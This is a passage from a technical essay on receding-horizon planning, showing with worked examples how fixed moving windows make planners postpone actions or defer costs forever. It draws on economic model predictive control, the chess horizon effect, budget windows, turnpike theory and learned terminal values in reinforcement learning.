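Each step of delay multiplies this value by 0.9, so a planner without a window enters at date 1.

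A planner with a window of three dates counts only the first three payments:

- If it enters now, it scores −1 + 0.9·3 − 0.81·1 = 0.89.
- If it waits one step and then enters, it scores 0 − 0.9·1 + 0.81·3 = 1.53.

The planner therefore waits, intending to enter at date 2. The delay makes the window end on a payment of +3 instead of −1, and the next payment of −1 falls on date 4, which the planner doesn't count. It faces the same choice with the same numbers at date 2 and at every later date, so it never enters and receives nothing.

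The same postponement can happen to any planner whose model and window length stay the same over time, because its choice then depends only on its current state. If waiting leaves that state unchanged and the best plan begins with waiting, the planner will wait forever, whatever the rest of the plan contains. A planner with a fixed deadline at date 3 would stop waiting, because it would have only two dates left at date 2. Entering would then score 1.7, and the planner would enter as planned.

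The result depends on the window length in an unexpected way.

| H | Enter at once | Wait one step, then enter | What the planner does | Value of the realised path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | outside the window | waits forever | 0 |
| 2 | 1.70 | −0.90 | enters | 8.95 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 1.53 | waits forever | 0 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 0.80 | enters | 8.95 |
| 5 | 2.42 | 2.77 | waits forever | 0 |
| 6 | 4.19 | 2.18 | enters | 8.95 |
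| 7 | 3.66 | 3.77 | waits forever | 0 |
| 8 | 5.10 | 3.29 | enters | 8.95 |
| 9 | 4.67 | 4.59 | enters | 8.95 |

Longer waits inside the window don't change any of these choices. With H = 1 the window contains only the initial loss, so the planner never plans to enter and has no plan to abandon. With H = 3, 5 or 7, at every date it plans to enter at the next one. With an even window, the last payment in the window is +3 if it enters at once, so it has no reason to delay. From H = 8 onwards it enters whether the window is odd or even.

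A longer window can therefore do worse than a shorter one. Extending the planner's window from six dates to seven would reduce the value of the realised path from 8.95 to zero.

To see how discounting affects this, compare the two plans payment by payment for an odd H. Entering at once is worse by 1 at the first date, better by 4 at the second, worse by 4 at the third, and so on, alternating to the end of the window. With the weights included, entering at once has an advantage of

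4γ·(1 − γ^(H−1))/(1 + γ) − 1.

With no discounting, the advantage is −1 for every odd window, so the planner waits forever. With γ = 0.9, the advantage becomes positive at H = 9, because the payments near the edge of the window have too little weight to outweigh the loss from delay. With γ = 0.99, the planner waits forever for every odd window up to 69 dates, although the cycle is now worth about 99. A more patient planner has more to gain from the cycle, but it also gives more weight to the payments at the edge, so it needs a longer window.

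Waiting forever is a bad result by the planner's own standards. If the window only approximates a longer sum, the planner loses the full 8.95. If the three-date window instead expresses what the planner cares about, then at every date it would rather have entered at date 1 than wait forever. Entering is worth 0.89 to it at date 1. Having entered, it would value the next three payments at 4.53 at date 2, 0.89 at date 3, and so on alternately, compared with zero if it had kept waiting.

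### Counterexamples from control theory

Control theorists have found the same failure in economic model predictive control (MPC), which directly minimises a quantity such as energy use instead of steering a system towards a given set point. Müller and Grüne give two counterexamples in *Economic model predictive control without terminal constraints*. Without terminal constraints, a plan may end in any state, so designers do not have to know the best long-run behaviour in advance.

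Their first system has three states, −1, 0 and 1, and starts at −1. The planner minimises its average cost over the next N steps, without discounting. The possible moves and their costs are as follows, where ε is any positive number:

- From −1, it can stay or move to 0, at a cost of 1 either way.
- From 0, it has to move to 1, at a cost of 1 − 2ε.
- From 1, it has to move back to 0, at a cost of 1 + ε.

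Alternating between 0 and 1 costs 1 − ε/2 per step on average, which is less than the cost of 1 for staying at −1. If N is even, the planner moves to 0 at once and then follows the cycle. If N is odd, it plans to stay for one step and then move, but it makes the same plan again at every step and so remains at −1 forever. For N = 3, moving at once costs 1 + (1 − 2ε) + (1 + ε) = 3 − ε, while staying for one step first costs 1 + 1 + (1 − 2ε) = 3 − 2ε. As in the entry example, the delay leaves the step that costs 1 + ε outside the window.

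Because there is no discounting, this happens for every odd window, however long. If we add a discount factor of 0.9 to their costs, windows of 3, 5, 7 and 9 steps still fail, but all windows of 10 or more steps succeed. The value of ε affects only the size of the loss. Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation*, set ε at 0.5, so the planner incurs a cost of 1 per step when it could achieve 0.75.

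The failure can also occur when both halves of the cycle cost the same, as in Müller and Grüne's second system. Both moves between 0 and 1 now cost 1 − ε, and the costs at −1 are unchanged. There is also a fourth state, 2. Moving from 1 to 2 costs only 1 − 5ε, but moving back costs 10. For any ε below 3, the cycle between 0 and 1 is still the best long-run behaviour.

A plan that ends with the step to state 2 includes the low-cost move and leaves the cost of 10 outside the window. The best plan therefore reaches state 1 just before its last move. If N is odd, the planner does this by setting out at once. If N is even, it has to wait one step first, so now the even windows keep it at −1 forever and it never makes the low-cost move. Müller and Grüne state this for every even window of two or more steps, but state 2 is three moves away from −1, so the pattern can begin only at four steps.

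*Economic model predictive control without terminal constraints for optimal periodic behavior* (Müller and Grüne, 2016) again introduces the problem with two counterexamples. In the original pair, carrying out two steps of each plan before replanning removes the failure. Schwenkel and colleagues show that weights that decrease linearly towards the end of the window also remove it in the first system. *On discount functions for economic model predictive control without terminal conditions* (Schwenkel, Briem and colleagues, 2024) extends their guarantees to a wider class of weights.

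Requiring each plan to end on a good cycle does not always help. *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2020) considers a planner that must end every plan on a repeating cycle. The planner chooses the cycle and adds its cost to the total. In the paper's example, the system starts in state 0, where staying costs 1 per step. Moving to state 1 is free. The best cycle alternates between states 1 and 2, where moving from 1 to 2 costs 1 + ε and moving back gains 1.

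With a window of two steps, the planner can wait and then move to 1, at a total cost of 1, or move to 1 at once and continue to 2, at a total cost of 1 + ε. Both plans end on the best cycle, so the planner chooses the lower-cost plan and waits. It keeps waiting forever at a cost of 1 per step, while the cycle would cost only ε/2 per step on average. The same can happen with arbitrarily long windows of even length. The requirement fixes where the plan ends, but not when the planner joins the cycle.

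These counterexamples have only three or four states, and Köhler and colleagues call theirs "academic". They prove that the failure is possible but not that it is common. It could still matter in practice, because water networks, electricity networks and building heating normally run in cycles, following daily patterns in prices or temperatures. Köhler and colleagues also note that some chemical reactors produce more when they run in cycles than in a steady state. Müller and Grüne cite an earlier, more reassuring result for systems where a steady state is best. Under suitable conditions, the average cost in these systems approaches the best possible value as the window grows.

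### A bill that never comes due

A planner can also lose by pushing a cost beyond its window, even without ever changing its plan. Suppose it owes 10 and can postpone payment indefinitely for a fee of 1 per step. Its window covers five dates, and its discount factor is 0.95.

At date 1, paying the bill costs 10. Paying the fee at all five dates in the window costs

1 + 0.95 + 0.903 + 0.857 + 0.815 = 4.52,

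and the bill itself then lies beyond the edge, where it has no weight. Any plan that pays the bill later in the window costs more than 10, since a step of delay saves 5 per cent of the bill, or 0.5, and costs a fee of 1. The planner therefore pays the fee and plans to go on paying it. At date 2 it owes the same bill and makes the same choice.

If the planner pays the fee forever, the present cost is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, twice the cost of paying the bill at once. Yet there is no reversal, because at every date the planner does what it planned to do at all the earlier dates whose horizon included that date.

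The planner in the entry example reverses its plan at every step, and the planner with the bill never does, but both lose because the window cuts off the consequences of a decision. Forcing each planner to keep to its plans would make the first enter the cycle but would not help the second.

A longer window does help with the bill. From H = 14 onwards, the fees inside the window cost more than 10, so the planner pays at once. The threshold is 14 because 10 is half the cost of paying the fee forever, and half of the total discount weight lies within the effective horizon of about 13.5 steps.

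In this example, limiting the number of deferrals causes a reversal and prevents most of the loss. If the planner can put off the bill only six times, it has to pay by date 7, which enters the window at date 3. The planner must then count the bill, so it drops its plan to keep paying fees and pays the 10 immediately. The two fees and the bill have a total present cost of 10.98.

In the unlimited case, whether putting off the bill is a mistake depends on what the window represents. If the planner cares about all later dates but cannot compute that far, putting off the bill is a mistake that costs it 10. If it cares only about the next five dates, it gets what it wants at date 1, a cost of 4.52 instead of 10. From date 2 onwards, however, it would prefer to have paid at date 1, since it would then owe nothing. Its preferences at different dates therefore conflict, unlike in the entry example.

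### The horizon effect in game-playing programs

Chess programmers met this problem early. A program that searches to a fixed depth has to score positions in which the game is still going on. It uses a static evaluation function, which estimates the value of a position from features such as the pieces left on the board. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) used the name "horizon effect" for the errors that arise when this function is combined with a limit on the search. In *Chess as Problem Solving*, Berliner (1974) wrote that anything the function cannot detect at the end of the search "does not exist as far as the program is concerned".

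Suppose a program looks three half-moves ahead: its own move, the opponent's reply and its own next move. The opponent threatens to capture a bishop that the program cannot save. If the program makes a quiet move, the reply captures the bishop, and the search detects the loss. If the program first attacks something that the opponent has to defend, the capture moves to the fourth half-move, beyond the limit. The bishop now appears safe, so the program prefers the attacking move, even if it loses a pawn. It can try the same on its next turn.

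ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* presents a classic position of this kind from Berliner's thesis, in which Black's pawns are bound to capture a white bishop. Any human player can see the bishop is lost, but early programs that looked three half-moves ahead had trouble with it. The Chess Programming Wiki quotes a definition by the computer scientist Tony Marsland, who describes delaying moves that push an inevitable loss beyond the maximum search depth.

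The delaying moves correspond to the fee and the loss of the bishop to the bill. The chess example is closest to the case with a limited number of deferrals, because a player eventually runs out of useful threats. The program then loses the bishop anyway, along with whatever it gave up to delay the loss.

Unlike the bill example, the chess example also has a score at the end of the search, meant to represent the rest of the game. A planner with such a score does not treat everything beyond its window as worthless, but it can still go wrong if the score leaves out a loss that is about to happen. Programs of Berliner's day often continued the search in unstable positions, for example where one side was about to capture a queen, until the position became quiet. Berliner argued that the horizon effect could cause arbitrary errors even in these programs.

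Berliner thought the problem helped explain why chess programs had hardly improved between 1968 and 1973, and he wanted searches to end for reasons within the position, not at a preset depth. In 1992, Marsland still called the effect an "unresolved defect" of chess programs. Lattimore and Hutter are less worried about fixed-depth search in games. They say serious inconsistency seems rare in practice, presumably because few strategic games have rewards like those in their example. They offer no data for this, and a game program can lose material to the horizon effect without the endless postponement they have in mind.

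### Budget windows

Governments use moving windows when they limit the cost of new laws. In the United States, Congress commonly judges tax and spending proposals by their effect over the next ten years, and the period moves forward with each new budget. Auerbach (2004), in *Budget Windows, Sunsets, and Fiscal Control*, studies how legislators respond to such a limit. If the window is short, they can move costs beyond its end.

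Legislators can also use a "sunset", a clause that makes a tax provision expire on a set date. Suppose the rules allow a tax cut to cost no more than 50 over ten years, and legislators want a permanent cut that costs 10 a year. The permanent version would cost 100 over the ten years, but a version that expires after five years costs 50 and meets the limit. When it expires, legislators can renew it for another five years under the same limit, and they can repeat this indefinitely. The cut is then permanent in effect, although no budget ever shows its full cost.

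Sunsets also have ordinary uses. In *Red sails in the sunset*, Auerbach mentions the tax credits for research and for low-income housing, which came up for reconsideration in the 1990s, and temporary measures to stabilise the economy. He objects that sunsets had begun to subvert the budget process under the Bush administration. An expiry date in a law is therefore weak evidence of what legislators intend, since some expect to review the provision when the date comes and others expect to renew it.

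The budget case therefore differs from that of the planner with the bill, which gives later costs no weight. Legislators may understand the later costs and use the window to keep them out of the official total. The window is part of the budget rule and need not match how far ahead legislators look. A renewal can also reflect an election or a change in the economy, so it is not necessarily a reversal, meaning a change made without new information.

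Auerbach looks for an optimal window length, since a window can be too long as well as too short. A very long window includes years for which current legislation means little, because later legislatures can change it. It also lets legislators offset spending today by shifting burdens to the people the budget rules are meant to protect, for instance with a tax rise scheduled for the distant future. He argues that a suitably designed window would remove the incentive to use sunsets to avoid the limit.

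## How much is lost when plans are abandoned

A planner can abandon a plan and lose nothing, or keep to every plan and pay twice as much as it needed to. The examples so far cover all four combinations of keeping or abandoning plans and ending up on a good or bad path. The table measures loss as the shortfall from the best infinite path, discounted to date 1 with the planner's own γ. This is the right standard if the window approximates a longer sum.

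| Example | Changes of plan | Loss on the realised path | Loss if the planner had to keep its plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry, H = 3 | at every date | 8.95 | 0.89 |
| Two rewards, H = 5, no early commitment | one | 0 | 2.2 |
| Deferred bill, H = 5 | none | 10 | 10 |
| Entry, H = 8 | none | 0 | 0 |

The planner carries out only the first action of each plan, so how strongly events beyond the window should influence that action is a better guide to the loss than the number of reversals.

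### The turnpike property

In many control problems that influence is weak. Long optimal plans tend to go to the best steady state (the state with the lowest running cost among those where the system can remain), stay near it most of the time, and leave it shortly before the end. Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow named this the turnpike property in 1958, after the American word for a highway. A driver on a long journey can save time by going a little out of the way to join the highway and leaving it only near the destination. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) traces the observation to work by Ramsey in 1928 and von Neumann in 1938.

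The property holds if, for every distance ε > 0, the number of dates that an optimal plan spends farther than ε from the steady state has an upper limit that does not depend on the plan's length. If the planner doubles the length of a long plan, nearly all the extra dates lie close to the steady state.

*Dissipativity and optimal control* includes an investment problem that has this property. An investor who puts x into a company gets back 5·x^0.34 one period later and divides it between consumption c and new investment. The reward is ln c, without discounting. If we ignore a small required minimum investment, the best share to reinvest with H dates left is

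(a + a² + … + a^(H−1)) / (1 + a + a² + … + a^(H−1)), with a = 0.34.

With a window of five dates, the investor plans to reinvest 33.7, 33.1, 31.3, 25.4 and finally 0 per cent of the return, so every plan ends by running the company down. But the investor carries out only the first step of each plan before reversing the rest, and so reinvests 33.7 per cent at every date, close to the 34 per cent that is best over an unlimited time. The reversals do almost no harm. Investment settles at 2.20 instead of 2.23, and consumption settles less than 0.01 per cent below the best steady level.

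The final stretch exists because the plan gives no value to whatever remains at its end. Faulwasser and Grüne illustrate this with a fishery whose highest sustainable fish density is 5 and whose best steady state has a density of 2.75. Near the end of the plan, the fishery catches fish at the maximum rate. If the window is long enough, replanning always happens before this overfishing begins. A plan can also leave the steady state because the designer requires it to end elsewhere or attaches a terminal value that favours another state.

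If the beginning of a plan hardly depends on its end, engineers can save computation by calculating only the beginning accurately. In a heating problem that Faulwasser and Grüne describe, each plan covers 10 units of time and the planner carries out the first 0.5. A numerical grid designed for accuracy in that first part led to a realised path that scored better on the problem's objective than the path from a standard grid with the same number of points, particularly when the target temperatures changed.

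### When plans have this shape

The usual condition is strict dissipativity. Give every state a number, its "storage", with a lower limit over all states. A problem is strictly dissipative if some choice of storage satisfies the following at every possible step:

cost of the step − cost at the steady state ≥ storage after − storage before + p(distance),

where the penalty p is zero at the steady state and grows with the distance from it. A step can then be cheaper than the steady state only if it runs down storage. In the investment problem, storage rises with the amount invested, and the investor can enjoy unusually high consumption only by using up capital.

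Storage cannot fall forever, so the total saving from running it down is at most some constant C. The penalty, however, applies at every date away from the steady state. If a plan is farther than ε from the steady state at K dates, its total excess cost is therefore at least K·p(ε) − C. If the planner can also reach the steady state at a limited cost, so that the best plan's excess cost is at most C′, then K is at most (C + C′)/p(ε) for the best plan, however long it is.

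This limit applies to each plan, and extending it to the realised path takes a further step. Grüne shows in *Economic MPC without Terminal Constraints* that the average cost of the realised path exceeds the steady-state cost by at most an error that vanishes as the window grows. The main requirement, besides some continuity conditions, is that every plan passes close to the steady state at some date. In *A Lyapunov function for economic MPC without terminal conditions*, Grüne and Stieler limit the total loss over K steps. Their limit includes a term K·δ(H), where δ(H) shrinks as the window grows, and does so exponentially under further conditions. They compare the realised path only with paths that end at least as close to the steady state, because a path could otherwise achieve a lower cost just by running down storage at the end.

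The factor K means that a small error can recur at every step. In a second example from *Dissipativity and optimal control*, a state doubles at each step unless the planner corrects it, the cost is the square of the correction, and the state must stay between −2 and 2. The best steady state is 0, which needs no correction. With a window of five steps, the realised path settles at 0.187. From there, the planner plans the path

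0.187, 0.187, 0.281, 0.515, 1.006, 2.000,

which uses ever smaller corrections and lets the state drift to its limit just as the window ends. After the first step, the planner is where it was and makes the same plan again. It pays 0.035 per step forever, although bringing the state back to 0 would cost only 0.105 in total. With a window of ten steps, the state settles at 0.006, and the cost per step falls to about a thousandth of its former level.

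Engineers can check for the property informally by solving a problem for several starting states and plan lengths and looking for the common shape in the solutions. A proof requires a suitable storage function, which quickly becomes harder to compute as the number of state variables grows.

### What discounting changes

A planner that discounts future costs may do best to stay at a worse steady state, because the cost of moving to a better one can outweigh the later savings. Without discounting, a planner with enough time always gains by moving, as long as it can reach the better state. Grüne and Krügel (2021), in *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control*, point out that under discounting, several steady states with different costs can coexist, each the best place to stay for a planner that starts nearby.

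The deferred bill has two steady states of this kind, owing the money and having paid it. Paying the fee forever has a present cost of 1/(1−γ), so settling the bill of 10 is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.9. With a lower γ, a planner that keeps paying the fee is making the best choice.

| γ | Shortest window with which the planner pays the bill | Loss if it never pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | unlimited |
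| 0.95 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.91 | 25 | 1.1 |

As γ falls towards 0.9, the planner needs a longer window to make the right choice, but it loses less if it makes the wrong one.

Grüne and Krügel derive two thresholds for the discount factor. If the discount factor is above the first, any optimal path that stays near a locally best steady state converges to it. If it is below the second, any optimal path that starts near that steady state stays near it. When the first threshold is lower than the second, both results hold for discount factors between them. These results concern optimal paths with no window, so they help identify the steady state a planner should approach but not the window it needs to reach it.

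### Where the property fails

The stock example has no useful steady state, because the stock stays constant only if the planner consumes nothing. With H = 5 and γ = 0.95, the planner does only as well as if it had lost about 90 of its 100 units at the start and then consumed the rest in the best way. The equivalent loss is about 12 units with a window of 20 dates and about 1 unit with a window of 40.

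The investor also has logarithmic utility and a five-date window but loses almost nothing, because the effects of saving fade quickly. Raising one investment by 1 per cent raises the next return by 0.34 per cent, the one after by 0.12 per cent, and so on, so a five-date window includes nearly the whole benefit. In the stock example, however, a saved unit remains available until the planner consumes it, no matter how late that is.

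Strict dissipativity also fails if storage has no lower limit. Without the limits of −2 and 2, the optimal plan in the doubling example makes no correction, so the state grows without bound instead of staying near 0.

When the best long-run behaviour is a cycle, a planner may never reach it, even if its plans have a turnpike shape. In Müller and Grüne's first counterexample, nearly all of a plan over a long odd window lies on the best cycle, but the realised path never gets there. Near a steady state, by contrast, consecutive steps have almost the same stage cost, so the planner gains little by delaying a step to change which steps fall outside the window.

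### A bound for discounted problems

With discounting and bounded rewards, it is possible to limit the loss without assuming anything about steady states. Let V be the most that the planner could earn from a given state over an infinite horizon, and let D be the difference between the highest and lowest V among all states. At each date, the planner ranks its possible first actions by their best scores inside the window. It leaves out what follows the window, and this omitted part can differ between two plans by at most γ^H·D. Choosing the wrong first action therefore costs at most γ^H·D. The planner may repeat the mistake at every date, so the discounted total is at most

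γ^H·D/(1−γ).

If all rewards lie in a range of width R, then D is at most R/(1−γ), and the limit becomes R·γ^H/(1−γ)². Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre (1990) gave error bounds for planners of this type in Markov decision problems, where the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A different argument removes one factor of 1/(1−γ). Add a constant to every reward so that the lowest possible reward is 0. This changes no choices, because every plan covers the same number of dates. Let W_H be the best score over H dates. The planner receives a reward r and reaches a state from which the rest of its plan would score W_(H−1). Since no reward is negative, adding a date to the window cannot lower the best score, and so

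W_H(current state) ≤ r + γ·W_H(next state).

Applying this at each successive date shows that the realised path is worth at least W_H at the start. The best infinite path is worth at most W_H plus what it earns after the window, which is at most R·γ^H/(1−γ). The planner therefore loses at most R·γ^H/(1−γ) compared with the best infinite path.

No smaller bound on the loss holds for every problem with these rewards. Suppose one option gives no reward for H steps and then R at every step, while another gives a tiny reward immediately and nothing afterwards. A planner that looks H steps ahead chooses the second option and loses almost R·γ^H/(1−γ). It never changes its plan, so even a loss this close to the maximum can occur without a preference reversal.

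In the entry example, γ is 0.9 and the rewards run from −1 to 3, so R is 4. The planner either enters at date 1 and loses nothing, or never enters and loses 8.95. Any limit on the loss below 8.95 therefore proves that it enters.

| Limit on the loss | Below 1 from | Below 8.95 from |
|---|---|---|
| R·γ^H/(1−γ)² | H = 57 | H = 37 |
| R·γ^H/(1−γ) | H = 36 | H = 15 |
| γ^H·D/(1−γ), with D = 2.1 | H = 29 | H = 9 |

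In fact the planner enters with every window from H = 8 onwards. The last limit comes close because it accounts for how little the states differ in the long run. A planner about to receive +3 can expect 11.05, compared with 8.95 anywhere else. The two limits based on R allow for decisions as damaging as taking the wrong road, which the entry example does not contain. D is small whenever the planner can recover from a bad position with little loss of reward, which is close to what the turnpike property requires.

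The limits that use R don't apply to the stock example, because ln c has no lowest value.

### When the first action is certain to be right

If the planner chooses among a finite number of actions, a long enough window can remove the loss. Suppose that, over an infinite horizon, one first action is better than every other by at least g. The future beyond the window can change the comparison by at most γ^H·D. If γ^H·D is less than g, the planner chooses that action with this window and every longer one. Researchers call such a window length a planning horizon. Shapiro (1968) and Bean and Smith (1984) proved early theorems about when one exists.

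In the entry example, entering at once is 0.89 better than waiting one step, and D is 2.1, so this argument gives a planning horizon of 9. If two first actions are exactly equal in the long run, the planner's choice may depend on the window, but neither choice loses anything. A small gap requires a long window, but the loss can still be large because the planner can repeat the same mistake. In the entry example, waiting one step loses 0.89, while waiting forever loses 8.95.

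A planning horizon guarantees only that the first action is correct. The later part of the plan may still be wrong, and the planner may revise it many times while following the best possible path. When the choice is continuous, there may be no planning horizon. The investor's share approaches 34 per cent as the window grows but never reaches it.

The planner usually cannot use g, because calculating it would require the infinite solution. It can instead use the scores inside its window. If the best first action leads the next best by more than γ^H·D, it is also the best over an infinite horizon. When D is also unknown, R/(1−γ) can replace it. In the entry example, the planner chooses correctly from H = 8 onward, but this test first succeeds at H = 36, where entering leads by 0.94 and the omitted part can change the comparison by at most 0.90.

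### Weights that are nearly consistent

Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 15 limits how much the planner at date 1 loses, judged by its own weights, because it will use different weights later. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The loss is at most the sum of three terms. The first is the total change in the weights between successive dates up to some date t, where each change is the sum of the differences between the old and new weights on all the dates still to come. The second is the difference between the weights at date 1 and date t. The third is the value the original plan still has after t.

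To apply this to a moving window, give date t the weight γ^(t−1) whenever it lies inside the window. This rescaling leaves every choice the same. Successive windows then differ only in the date that enters, and the limit works out at

2·γ^H·(1−γ^H)/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.95 and H = 5, the limit is 7.0, which is too large to be useful because the rewards in the first window are worth at most 4.5 in total. The limit becomes informative only from H = 14. With H = 100 it is 0.24, compared with a possible total of 19.9. This supports Lattimore and Hutter's conclusion that rounding errors, or cutting off the weights at a large enough depth, cannot do much harm, but it doesn't show that short windows are safe.

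Small changes in the weights can also add up to a large loss. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the planner ignores the current reward and gives the same small weight δ to each later date up to an end date. At every step, it puts off a stream of good rewards for slightly better ones. Its loss comes close to the limit, although the weights change by only δ from one date to the next. The 2011 paper omits the proof of Theorem 15 to save space but includes the proof for this case.

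Because the theorem uses the weights at date 1, it also leaves out losses beyond the first window. The planner with the deferred bill has no regret by this measure, yet it pays 10 more than necessary over the long run. For the same reason, game-playing programs could suffer large losses even if serious inconsistency is rare in them, which is Lattimore and Hutter's impression. A program that keeps pushing the loss of a piece beyond its search limit may never change its plan.

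## Design changes that prevent reversals or their cost

A longer window would prevent most of these losses, but *GP--RL--MPC* (2026), a paper on control under uncertainty, notes that computing time and uncertain predictions limit the window's length in practice. Designers can instead keep the window short and add a value for whatever follows it, restrict where a plan may end, carry out several steps of each plan before replanning, or reduce the weights towards the window's edge. Some of these changes prevent reversals, while others only remove the loss that reversals cause.

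### An exact terminal value

A terminal value is a number added at the end of the window to stand for everything that comes after it. The objective at date k becomes

J_k = r_k + γ·r_(k+1) + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(k+H−1) + γ^H·V(state at date k+H).

Suppose V is exact, so that V(s) is the most the planner could earn from state s over an infinite horizon. It then satisfies the Bellman equation, the basic equation of dynamic programming:

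V(s) = the maximum, over all actions, of r + γ·V(next state).

With H = 1, the planner maximises the right-hand side of the equation, so it takes an optimal action. Replacing V(next state) with the maximum that equals it in the same equation gives the objective for H = 2. Each such replacement adds one date to the window and leaves the best total unchanged. So for every H, the best plan scores V(s) and begins with an action that is optimal over the infinite horizon.

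*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) uses this result and points out that the discount factor has to be the same inside the window, in the weight on the terminal value, and in the definition of V. Otherwise the short problem is no longer an exact version of the long one.

An exact terminal value V also removes the reversals, because it already counts the date that next enters the window, with its proper exponential weight. When the window moves forward one date, the planner's objective replaces V(state at date k+H) with the reward on that date plus γ times the value of the next state. By the Bellman equation, the maximum of this sum equals the V it replaces. The planner can therefore keep the rest of its old plan, add an optimal action at the end, and have an optimal plan for the new window.

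All the running examples come out right with their original short windows:

- In the entry example with H = 3, V is 11.05 just before a payment of +3 and 8.95 otherwise. Entering at once scores 0.89 + 0.729·11.05 = 8.95, and waiting one step scores 1.53 + 0.729·8.95 = 8.05. The planner enters at date 1.
- In the two-reward example, the planner at date 2 compares 8.1 for the 10 units with 10.5 for keeping the 15 units available. It plans for the 15 from the start, so it takes the right road even if the roads split at date 3.
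- In the stock example, V is 20·ln x plus a constant. The five dates in the window have a total weight of 4.52, and the stock left over has a weight of 0.774·20 = 15.48. Together they make 20, so the planner consumes 5 per cent of its stock, like a planner with no window.
- The planner with the bill counts the debt of 10 that remains after five fees. Putting off the bill now costs 4.52 + 7.74 = 12.26, so the planner pays.

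However, computing V requires solving the infinite-horizon problem, which the window was meant to avoid. A planner that already had V would need to look only one step ahead.

### What an approximate terminal value leaves

Suppose the designer has an estimate of V that is wrong by at most e in any state. The discounting reduces this error to γ^H·e by the time it reaches the planner's decision, so the comparison between two plans is off by at most 2·γ^H·e. The planner may make such a mistake at every date, which limits the total loss to

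2·γ^H·e/(1−γ).

Adding the same constant to every state's terminal value does not change the planner's choices, because only differences between states matter. A planner without a terminal value is therefore the special case in which every state has the same estimate. If D is again the difference between the highest and lowest V, the best constant estimate is off by at most D/2, and the formula gives the earlier limit of γ^H·D/(1−γ).

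A rough estimate of the terminal value is often enough. In the entry example with H = 3, being about to receive +3 is worth 2.11 more than being about to receive −1. The planner enters at once as long as its estimate of this gap is above 0.88, less than half the true figure. Hamze and colleagues, drawing on work by Bertsekas, give a general reason to expect this. Planning over a window with an approximate terminal value is equivalent to taking one step towards solving the Bellman equation with Newton's method, a fast method of successive correction. The resulting behaviour is therefore more accurate than the estimate. They conclude that the terminal value matters more than the length of the window.

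Errors in the terminal value can bring the reversals back. In the two-reward example, if the planner undervalues the 15 units by more than 22 per cent while they lie beyond the window, it plans for the 10 units until date 5 and then switches, as it did with no terminal value.

A terminal value that overrates a later reward can make the planner switch from that reward to a sooner one, which a window with no terminal value cannot do. For example, if the later reward is 11 units instead of 15, the sooner reward of 10 units is the better choice. If the terminal value overrates the 11 units by a fifth, the planner intends at date 4 to wait for them, because they appear to score 10.2 against 9.0 for the sooner reward. At date 5 the later reward enters the window at its true size and scores 9.0 against 9.5, so the planner switches to the sooner reward.

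### Planners that learn the terminal value

Reinforcement learning programs learn from the rewards that follow their actions, and many of them learn an estimate of V. Researchers have combined these estimates with short windows for some years. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes TD-MPC2, a 2024 system that many later papers build on. TD-MPC2 draws many random action sequences, scores each by its discounted rewards over H steps plus a learned terminal value, and shifts its sampling towards the best ones. It then carries out one action and plans again. An earlier system, PETS, had no terminal value and needed a longer window to account for distant rewards, so errors in its learned model could accumulate over more steps.

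Hamze and colleagues apply the idea to a heavy truck on a simulated motorway. Their planner chooses speeds and lane changes over a three-step window and adds a terminal cost from a neural network trained beforehand. They compared it with a planner that had no terminal cost, one that estimated the terminal cost by simulating a fixed driving policy beyond the window, and the network driving on its own. The planner with the network's terminal cost had no collisions and the lowest cost of all the configurations. The truck's sensors are noisy, and uncertainty about other vehicles' positions grows with every predicted step, so a short window avoids the least certain predictions as well as being faster to compute.

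Two other papers test parts of this design. *TACTIC* (2026) has a robot manipulate objects with its whole arm. In a maze task, the planner succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with a learned terminal value and in 2 of 10 without it. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but one this large could easily arise by chance in so few trials (an exact test gives p = 0.17). *Soft MPCritic* (2026) found that shortening the window from 20 steps slowed learning, though a five-step planner still reached high performance after two million time steps of training. The window helped to train the terminal value as well as to choose actions, and a short window contributed less information from the model.

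*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) found that TD-MPC2 learns values that are too high. The error is tolerable in simple tasks but enormous in tasks with many joints to control, such as making a humanoid run. The paper also proves that model errors and value errors affect performance separately, so a better model does not remove the loss caused by value errors.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports the opposite error for a version of TD-MPC2 trained without the planner. When the researchers tested this version on a stronger system's runs in a simulated dog-running task, it underrated the runs and predicted almost the same value for all of them. The less a terminal value distinguishes good states from bad ones, the more the planner relies only on rewards inside its window. Training with the planner made the errors much smaller, because the planner's random action sequences led the system into states that it had underrated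 or never visited.

A planner searches for the plan with the highest score, so it tends to favor states whose value is overestimated. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) guards against this by training several value networks and lowering the terminal value where they disagree. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) applies the learned value to every waypoint of a planned path. The dynamic-programming argument covers only a value added once, at the end, so it gives no guarantee for this variant.

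These papers measure success, cost and value error. A planner can do well on all three and still revise its plans often, provided the first action of each plan is good.

### Households that plan like chess programs

Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, uses the same structure to model people in an economy. Like chess and go programs, they look ahead a finite distance and evaluate the situation they reach with a value function learned from experience. The households in Caliendo and Aadland's model, by contrast, plan as if nothing followed the window.

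Woodford uses the model to study what happens when a central bank commits to a fixed interest rate for a long time. Standard models assume that everyone works out all the consequences for the indefinite future. Some of these models yield "neo-Fisherian" predictions, in which holding the interest rate low for long enough brings inflation down. He finds that these predictions depend on applying the standard assumption where it is unreliable. In other circumstances, his model and the standard one give similar results.

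The example also shows a weakness of any terminal value learned from experience. A household cannot have learned from the past how a newly announced policy will affect years beyond its window. Until its value function reflects the policy, the household would revise its plans as those years entered the window, even though it already knew about the announcement.

### Restricting where a plan may end

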